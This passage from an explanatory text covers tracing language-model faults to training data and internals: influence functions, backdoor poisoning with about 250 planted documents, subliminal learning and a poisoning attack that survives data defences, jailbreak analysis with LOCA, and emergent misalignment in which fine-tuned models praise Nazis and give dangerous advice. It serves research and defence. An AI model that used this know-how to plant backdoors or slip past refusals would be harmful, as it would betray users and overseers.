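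Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the finished model without retraining it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

```
I(z, q)  =  g_qᵀ × H⁻¹ × g_z
```

Here z is a training example, and the query q consists of the prompt and the output under investigation. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

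- g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. At the end of an ideal training run, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Removing z upsets the balance by an amount proportional to g_z.
- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the imbalance into a movement of the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the remaining examples hold the weights in place and they hardly move. Where it is nearly flat, they move a long way.
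- g_q is the gradient of the loss on the query, and it converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output.

Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the query's loss if z were removed from the training data. A large positive score means the output would become less likely without z.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use in its place. Gradient similarity omits the Hessian and measures how far the gradients g_q and g_z overlap, much like the inner sum that determines how one training step shifts another output. EK-FAC, a more faithful method, approximates each layer's block of the Hessian by a product of two much smaller tables. TrackStar and TRAK estimate the curvature from the gradients themselves.

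The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum, with the loss rising in every direction. Deep networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions, where the Hessian's inverse doesn't exist or gives a step in the wrong direction. The usual fix is to alter the Hessian so that it can be inverted, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the formula then estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. The formula is also a linear approximation, so it predicts the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their separate effects, which is wrong whenever one example can substitute for another.

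### Attribution tested on language models

Since the assumptions fail, researchers have to test the scores by experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test in which they would know the right answer. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one GPT-2-style model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences their filter identified as containing the pattern. If only the first model gave "the boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "the boy hurt herself", it must have learned this from the removed sentences. They then scored a sample of five million training sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring ones contained the pattern.

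In the largest model, the share reached 86 percent for sentences of the type "there are few cars", but only 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25, a standard search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, scored 100 percent on the pronouns but fell behind the best influence method on two of the other patterns. Many of the apparent misses were loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but may still help a model learn to use one.

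The methods did worse on facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. At most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both the capital and the country. For the model trained on Wikipedia, typically 66 percent contained only one, for instance Paris without France. The models were small, and the researchers trained each on at most 5.6 billion tokens with a single random seed.

To find out why such methods fail, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one property of the data at a time in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on invented facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns v2. No other text could have taught the model these facts. When one document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 percent of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each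 fact, under 10 percent of TRAK's top 50 were the right ones. EK-FAC's score fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding documents that imitated the wording of the question but described a different function reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

At least some of the difficulty of tracing a fact to its training data comes from the tracing methods rather than the models. The gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token it should predict. When the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 for exactly the tokens that state the fact, so their gradients are close to zero, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage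 points for several methods, and in one case from 1 percent to 100.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic text and tracing facts, and found that no method was best on all three tasks and that simpler baselines performed well. The choice of method matters in a dispute between a vendor and the person who reported a flaw because, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns, someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

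The scores are more dependable for choosing a batch of examples to delete. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting, while training on only those examples strengthened it. These results are counterfactual evidence that the examples affect the trait, but they don't explain why. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes similar experiments and reports no convincing account of what the influential examples have in common. The top-ranked examples also differed between models.

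### Why removing one document at a time fails

Redundancy causes a more serious problem than low scores, and it matters most when someone has poisoned the training data. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger the attacker chose is present.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data at random, and repeated every configuration with three random seeds. Each planted document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random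 tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The researchers saw no successful attack with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, rose by more than 200 per token after the trigger, and the researchers regarded a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-weight model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

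Gibberish is a simple behaviour that anyone who saw it would notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour needs more planted documents, or whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German weakened slowly as training continued on clean text. They also planted a more dangerous behaviour during fine-tuning, making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Again, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

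Suppose that 250 planted documents create a backdoor and that 249 would have been enough. If any one of them is removed and the model is retrained, the backdoor still works. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives each planted document a score of about zero, the same as an unrelated cake recipe, even though removing all 250 would eliminate the backdoor. If the attacker had planted exactly as many as he needed, each document would look solely responsible. A document's score thus depends on how many others like it are in the corpus. This did not happen with the one-step spam filter, because every planted message moved its weight by the same amount.

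Halving the search space, the usual way to find a fault in a long list, doesn't work here either. If an attacker scatters 500 planted documents evenly through a corpus, each half contains about 250. A model trained on either half will probably have the backdoor, so the engineer still won't know where to look. If the corpus contains only 250 planted documents to begin with, she has to delete about 60 percent of it at random to bring the number down to 100, which leaves her with a considerably worse model.

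Ordinary knowledge is redundant too. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Their Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they were checking, and it lost only 261. The rest must have come from sentences the filter missed, related facts, or a guess at what usually goes with a name.

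An engineer can avoid this problem by removing documents in well-chosen groups. She can group them by influence score, if the scores are accurate enough to put most of the responsible documents in the same group. If she has provenance records, she can also group them by supplier and test everything from one website or contractor with a single retraining run, though an attacker can defeat this method by spreading his documents over many accounts. She could instead average a document's effect over many random subsets of the corpus, since some subsets will contain just too few of the other responsible documents to cause the fault without it, but that takes a training run for every subset.

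### When the data contains nothing to read

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which nobody would recognise the responsible documents even after finding them, contrary to the assumption made so far. They called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a language model, the teacher, in a system prompt that it loves cats, asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discards any answer containing anything besides numbers and separators. The experimenter then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than before the fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1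 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B.

They did not find it between models that had started from independent random weights. Their theory accounts for this, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher's preference correspond to a small change δ in those weights. For any input x, write J for the table of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. If the student takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, then to a first approximation

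```
difference between their outputs on x:   J × δ
student's step:                          η × Jᵀ × J × δ
overlap of that step with δ:             η × ‖J × δ‖²   (never negative)
```

The input x can be anything, including numbers. Imitating the teacher on x either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves the distance along δ unchanged. If the two models started from different weights, the student's J differs from the teacher's and the argument no longer holds.

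The condition has since proved less strict than it looked. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small models with 160 million weights and compared each with control students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
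|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the chosen animal. A shared starting point isn't necessary for transfer, but it makes a large difference. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports weaker transfer between different models, and attributes it to parts of the signal specific to one model.

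Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of one of their small models, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong. In *Phantom Transfer*, though, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea into a poisoning attack. They report that it works whichever model produced the data, and that it survived 11 defences that operate on the data, including one that paraphrased every example.

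An investigator who reads such a dataset will find lists of numbers and nothing about cats. Text matching won't help, because the output and its source have no words in common. Statistics might help a little. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in their Pythia models but only 5 to 36 percent in another family of models, OLMo. An investigator with a clean dataset from the same model could therefore notice that certain numbers appear too often, but couldn't tell that the excess stands for an animal.

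Influence scores don't depend on what a document says, so they ought to be most useful for subliminal learning. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three scoring methods on three models, with three animals each. EK-FAC worked well on Qwen2.5-3B with dogs as the target. Training on only the top-scoring 30 percent of number sequences, or only the top-scoring 10 percent of individual tokens, passed on as much of the preference as training on the full set. With elephants, the scores separated the data much less well, and on OLMo-3-7B the scores for whole sequences were nearly useless except for dogs. The researchers could not explain the differences.

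Another method usually did better at picking out tokens. It compares the teacher with other teachers that prefer different animals and marks the tokens where they disagree. An investigator won't normally have those other teachers. She also has to know what to look for, since every influence score in the experiment started from a query about the chosen animal.

An investigator can use a record of which model generated the training data. If a company fine-tunes on another model's output, and that model later turns out to have a fault, the record gives a reason to suspect the dataset even though every line looks harmless. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) ranks training data as the part of a generative AI system with the greatest overall risk and recommends provenance tracking.

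### Tracing a poison after the attack

Poison traceback is the narrower task of finding the planted training examples that caused a single observed failure. One of the older methods, which Shan and colleagues published in 2022, sorts training examples into clusters and sets aside those that cannot account for the attack.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests a method that uses a model's internal representations to trace a backdoor to the training examples that caused it. The experimenters put the token "TY" in front of some instructions in a fine-tuning set and changed the sentiment of the responses. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor, the method found the planted examples with nearly 100 percent precision. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and planted examples were so similar. The test was a favourable case, however, because the trigger was always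 the same short token, and a real attacker could vary it.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies code-completion models. An attacker puts insecure code into public repositories, a provider fine-tunes a model on it, and a user later reports that the model suggested unsafe code. The paper's system, CodeTracer, works from that report and the fine-tuning data, and needs no gradients. First, a separate language model writes a structured description of the unsafe code. CodeTracer then splits the training files into functions and uses a code-comparison model to retrieve the files closest to the reported snippet. Finally, the language model checks whether each retrieved file contains the same unsafe logic.

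In a typical test, the fine-tuning set held 80,000 clean files and 20 planted ones. A method that wrongly flagged one clean file in a thousand would flag 80 clean files, four times the number of planted ones. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false positives against ten kinds of attack, including two they designed to evade the system.

Those results depend on several conditions. The provider must have kept the entire fine-tuning set. The poison must be in that set rather than in the far larger pretraining data, which Gao and colleagues assume to be clean. Users must report failures honestly, and those failures must come from a backdoor, although unbalanced data could cause similar ones.

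CodeTracer also looks for files that contain the same unsafe logic, not for files that influenced the model. This is sensible when an attacker has to show the model the code he wants it to write. But the search would also match a careless programmer's file with the same mistake, and it would find nothing if a preference had been passed on through number sequences. An engineer could confirm the diagnosis only by retraining the model without the suspected files and finding the behaviour gone. Even then, the engineer may want to examine the collection process that accepted files from strangers, because it will accept more malicious files.

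### What an outside reporter can do

Most people who find a flaw in a commercial model have neither its weights nor its training data, so they can't compute an influence score or retrain the model. They can search the web for distinctive phrases in the output, or use a tool like OLMoTrace if the model's training data is published, but both methods only find text that resembles the output.

An outsider can still make the developer's search easier by reporting the exact prompt and output, which are all that CodeTracer needs from a user. An almost identical prompt that gets a normal answer is also worth including. For two of the four patterns that Sindlinger and colleagues studied, the scores picked out the right sentences only when the researchers compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one.

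Shortening the prompt helps, as it did with the login form, and so does trying slight variations of what remains. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned behaved normally when the trigger was slightly wrong. If one exact string causes a failure and slight variations of it don't, a backdoor becomes more plausible, though adversarial examples can be just as sensitive to small changes.

The report should also include the system prompt, if the reporter knows it, and the model version. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, and in 13 percent with no system prompt. A developer who tested the model without that prompt might conclude that the flaw didn't exist.

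For a model with downloadable weights, an outsider can run the same prompt on its base model. If the base model fails too, the fault probably predates the fine-tuning. It may even be possible to find traits in the weights that are hidden in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a technique called the weight lens, which identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model tested from the weights of that one model.

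## Locating a fault inside the network

An engineer who has a model's weights can also look for the cause inside the model. She can also examine the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from one input. Finding a cause in the activations shows her where the relevant information travelled during one failure, but she would need to find one in the weights to have something she could change permanently. Most of the methods researchers use start from activations, so she may not know what to change even after a successful diagnosis.

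### Copying a state from one run into another

At each layer, a language model holds one list of activations for every token in its context window. Activation patching means copying such a list from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

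1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the answer, "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token replace the activations with the saved ones. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activations were enough to produce that answer. If it still answers "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts was elsewhere. Researchers repeat the third run for many layers and tokens to map where copying has an effect.

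To diagnose a flaw, the engineer compares a failing input with a working one. If a shop's AI assistant has revealed one customer's order to another, she looks for a nearly identical message that the assistant handles correctly. She then copies activations from the working run into the failing one, one location at a time, until the leak disappears. AURORA also compared failing runs with working ones, but it only observed their state, whereas the engineer also changes it.

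The effect is usually partial, so she needs a scale. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a fraction that is 0 when the copy has no effect and 1 when it fully restores the right answer:

```
effect  =  (p_patched − p_failing) / (p_working − p_failing)
```

Here p is the probability of the right answer. In one of their examples, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. When they add random noise to the tokens of the landmark's name, the probability falls to 0.001. A copied state that brought the probability back to 0.5 would have an effect of 0.54. This version of patching, which uses noise instead of a second prompt, is called causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that people also use that name for patching in general.

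The results of activation patching can depend on how the experiment is set up. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the measure of success or the way the input is corrupted could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Some kinds of corruption may also push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore proposes that a second team reproduce some of the patches and repeat the analysis with other measures, prompts and random seeds. It also recommends that auditors check for redundant components.

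Redundancy can mislead an engineer whose method is otherwise sound. Suppose that components A and B each compute a warning signal, which is 1 on a harmful request that the model refuses and 0 on a reworded version that it answers. If she copies one component's signal from one run to the other, the result depends on how the model combines the two signals and on which run she copies from.

| The model refuses if | Copy A's signal from the refused run into the answered run | Copy A's signal from the answered run into the refused run |
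|---|---|---|
| Either signal is 1 | Refusal returns | Model still refuses |
| Both signals are 1 | Model still answers | Refusal disappears |

In the top row, A looks like the whole explanation in one experiment and irrelevant in the other, and B would give the same results. Copying a state from the refused run tests whether that state is sufficient for refusal, and copying into the refused run tests whether the state is necessary. She needs both experiments, and she has to patch A and B together to see how they interact.

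### Features, directions and rival explanations

Copying a whole list of activations shows where the network holds information, but not what that information represents. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because features overlap, so researchers look for directions in the activations that each correspond to one concept.

A direction v is a list of numbers, one for each activation in h, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The strength of the feature is the dot product h · v. With only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8), a failing run with h = (5, 0) has a strength of 3, and a working run with h = (5, 5) has a strength of 7. Patching along v moves the failing run's activations to (7.4, 3.2), which raises the strength to 7 without changing the part of h at right angles to v. A related technique, steering, adds a multiple of v to the activations of many or all tokens. It doesn't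 need a second run, but the experimenter has to guess how much to add, and adding too much makes the model produce nonsense.

Researchers can find a direction from labelled examples or, without labels, by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list:

```
f  =  φ(W_e × h + b_e)     feature strengths, nearly all of them zero
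ĥ  =  W_d × f + b_d        reconstruction of the activations
```

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, and the W and b terms are the autoencoder's own weights. Training minimizes the difference between ĥ and h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each feature has a direction in W_d. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and guesses what they have in common. The name may be wrong, and any part of h missing from the reconstruction is left unnamed.

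Several explanations can fit the behaviour of a network, even one small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps. The researchers tested candidate algorithms by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and checking whether the outputs agreed. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places. They also found many subnetworks that reproduced the full network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same subnetwork.

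Having several correct explanations is less of a problem for a root cause claim than it may seem, because an engineer only needs to find a part that passes the counterfactual test. But XOR has just four possible inputs, so explanations that agree on those four can't differ on any others, whereas two explanations of a language model can agree on every prompt she has tested and still predict different results for the next one.

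### Why one particular jailbreak worked

Patching becomes harder when the failing and working inputs look very different, as when a jailbreak wraps a one-line request in several paragraphs of role-play. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method for this case. LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It then looks for the smallest set of changes to the activations that makes the model refuse again.

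LOCA first repeats or skips tokens of the plain request so that they line up with those of the jailbreak. It then compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible first token of its reply on the two prompts. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For every token and every feature in a sparse autoencoder, LOCA estimates how the divergence would change if that feature, at that token, took its strength from the refused run:

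```
predicted change  =  (∇KL · v) × ((h_refused − h_jailbroken) · v)
```

The first factor is the slope of the divergence along v, and the second is the distance to move. If the slope is −0.5 and the strength has to rise by 1.5, LOCA predicts that the divergence will fall by 0.75. It makes the change with the best predicted result, recalculates all the estimates and repeats. On one of the models, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81.

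Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 attacks made by 35 methods and allowed up to 20 changes per attack.

| Chat model | Average number of changes | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 to 8 | Early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | Layer 10 |

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with adapted versions of two methods that other researchers published in 2025 for finding features that affect refusal. Both generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. These methods average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at the start, so they don't account for how one change alters the effect of the next. LOCA also did worse when Kumar and Ahuja gave it the same two limitations. The comparison is a little unfair, since neither of the older methods was designed to explain a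 single jailbreak.

A reply counts as a refusal here if its first token matches the one the model gave when it refused. This check takes little compute but can be wrong, because a reply that begins with "I" may go on to refuse or to comply. In about 10 percent of the eligible Llama pairs, the two replies began with the same word. The researchers also had an automated grader judge complete answers for 50 Llama cases, and LOCA again did better than the other methods.

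Kumar and Ahuja examined in detail one jailbreak in which Llama was told that it was operating in a privileged mode and then helped with an illegal purchase. In a middle layer, strengthening a feature that is active on harmful requests and weakening one that is active on requests for computer code made the model refuse again. A plausible reading is that the role-play made the request look like a harmless programming task. In an early layer, restoring the refusal took five changes, which were much harder to interpret. One weakened a feature with no clear pattern, and the last strengthened a feature that is most active on harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

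So the same failure has at least two sufficient explanations in one model, only one of which makes sense to a reader. LOCA also worked about as well when the researchers paired the tokens of the two prompts at random. They suspect that most tokens of the refused request carry the same safety information. Either way, it would be unwise to draw conclusions from which word of the plain request supplied a value.

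LOCA gives a local explanation, which covers one failure. Much of the earlier research looked for a global one, such as a single direction for refusal or harmfulness that all jailbreaks weaken. A global explanation would be more useful for a repair because it would also cover related failures. But Kumar and Ahuja cite a study in which models still represented the request as harmful in 90 percent of successful jailbreaks. Other studies they cite found that different jailbreak strategies work through different mechanisms. If so, one global explanation will be wrong about many individual reports. LOCA's changes, however, apply to a single run and must be copied from a refused version of the same request, so a developer can't ship them as a fix. She could still run LOCA on a hundred reports and see whether the same features recur.

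### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a model's weights. Their method, ROME, replaces one fact with another by changing the weights in a single layer. On average, tracing had found the largest effects in fairly early layers, and editing there worked well. Editing seemed to work because tracing had found where the model stored the facts.

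Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. For each one, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and then used ROME to insert a false fact at the same layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, but editing those layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the average score was 99 percent. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative there, at −0.13, and close to zero in most other layers. Hase and colleagues found that the edited layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

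These percentages need care because ROME scored above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer probably predicts the score largely because of that one bad layer. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the editing task used the same noisy input as the tracing. Even then, always editing a fairly early layer worked better than using tracing to choose one.

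Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change can override that fact. A change in one layer can apparently override information that other layers have built up. An engineer who finds where a fault is stored still has to find out where to repair it, and a successful repair doesn't prove that she identified the fault's location correctly.

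Wang and Veitch (2025) made this last point more strongly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted a training technique to find the best possible edit at a given location in a model's activations. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. The practical lesson is to repeat the edit at random locations and report both results.

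Location matters for some methods. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) compares a technique that edits selected neurons with a version that edits random ones. The technique depended on selecting the right neurons, whereas ROME performed only slightly worse without its localisation step. Editing more neurons generally made the new fact carry over better to related questions but tended to increase the damage to unrelated memories. The counterfactual test requires an edit to carry over to related questions and leave unrelated memories intact, so no number of neurons is clearly best.

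### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of researchers tracing a surprising fault to something inside a model and then largely removing it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole the user had not asked for. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

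Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither appeared to cause broad misbehaviour. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and the cause seemed to be what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

Researchers at OpenAI then looked inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the fault didn't depend on code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect, and fine-tuning on good advice did not. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

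1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and measure the average strength of each of 2.1 million features from a sparse autoencoder.
2. Sort the features by how much fine-tuning had strengthened them, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each one. A feature counts as causal if strengthening it makes the original model misbehave and weakening it makes the fine-tuned model behave better.
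4. Read the texts on which the causal features are strongest.

The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine features in their final list related to sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

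Their explanation is that the model learned many characters from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because that is an easy way to reduce the loss, and those characters also behave badly in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account by extracting the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing them with random ones. This helps to distinguish a cause of misalignment from a by-product, since a direction found only in a misaligned model could be either.

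Reversing the fault took very little training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, after which only one ambiguous answer, 0.1 percent of the total, still counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice left 0.5 percent misaligned. That model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so health advice may have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without undoing what the model had originally learned.

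Wang and colleagues say theirs was a relatively easy case. Somebody had already found the misbehaviour, an automated grader could recognise it, and an existing set of prompts reproduced it without much sampling. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the harmful change was likely to be among the largest differences between the original and fine-tuned models. The researchers also had the fine-tuning data, so they could change it and retrain the model. A developer may lack most of these advantages if the fault dates from the original training.

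Later tests showed that some mitigations work less well than they seem to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers in the training set. Even with 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent. Mixing in good data had confined the fault to prompts that resembled the insecure examples.

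Training on good data afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 helpful examples, the rate of misaligned answers under the Python format was 0.41 percent, about ten times the rate without that format. The original model's rate was zero. Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on that set still behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o barely showed the effect. This control was therefore less reliable than it had seemed, although the secure-code control held up.

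### How close this comes to a debugger

Wang and colleagues were more optimistic about sparse autoencoders, which had given them testable hypotheses faster than simpler methods had. They hope that such tools could become an early-warning system. The toxic persona feature grew noticeably stronger when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An investigator might therefore have found these features without knowing what the fault was. The steering test could not then have shown that they caused it, because that test needs a known misbehaviour to measure.

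Critics doubt that such explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what the network really computes. Their best evidence is the XOR network and the successful edits at random locations. They also doubt that the explanations are complete. In OpenAI's own study, different bad datasets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature matched any of those mixtures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable features as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders, since retraining one from a different random start can give different features. It also warns that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

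Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring only that an explanation predict behaviour or make it possible to control it. That seems the right standard for root cause analysis, provided that the engineer tests the explanation on inputs that were not used to find it. The persona account has done well by this standard. It held across several kinds of bad advice and in a comparison with random directions. LOCA's explanations have not yet been tested in a comparable way, since each applies to one prompt.

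An engineer can already read and overwrite a network's internal state as easily as she can a program's in a debugger, but she doesn't know what the state should have been. With mruby, she knew that the register should have held an address. Nobody has written down how strong a feature in a language model should be, so she has to take the correct strength from a run or a model that works. OpenAI's diagnosis used the model before fine-tuning as this reference, and LOCA uses the refused request. If a flaw has been there since the original training and the model fails on every version of the request, she has no working run or model to use for comparison.

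## Instructions and data in the same channel

The cause of a failure may lie in the training data, the weights, or the text in the context window when the failure occurred. In a language model, that text includes both the developer's instructions and the data the model is processing. Telephone networks once carried control signals in the same channel as callers' voices, and telephone companies had to redesign the networks to stop people from abusing this.

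### The 2,600 Hz tone

In the 1960s, a caller could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into it. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, recounts that a plastic whistle given away with a breakfast cereal produced the right note. The network's equipment used that tone for signalling and sent it along the same path as people's voices. Because of this design, called in-band signalling, the equipment at the other end could not tell an operator's signal from a whistle. Other callers imitated the tones that reported dropped coins, or those of repair equipment.

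AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret. Such measures stopped particular tricks, much as banning hyphens would have stopped one attack on the login form. The vulnerability went away only when AT&T redesigned its switches. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, sent control commands on a separate channel, so a whistle on the voice line could no longer control the switches.

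The telephone fault was easy to diagnose because each command had a particular frequency. An engineer could have listened to a line and noted when a caller's sound became an instruction. A language model also receives instructions and data through a single channel, but nobody has a list of the inputs it will treat as commands.

### One request as the model receives it

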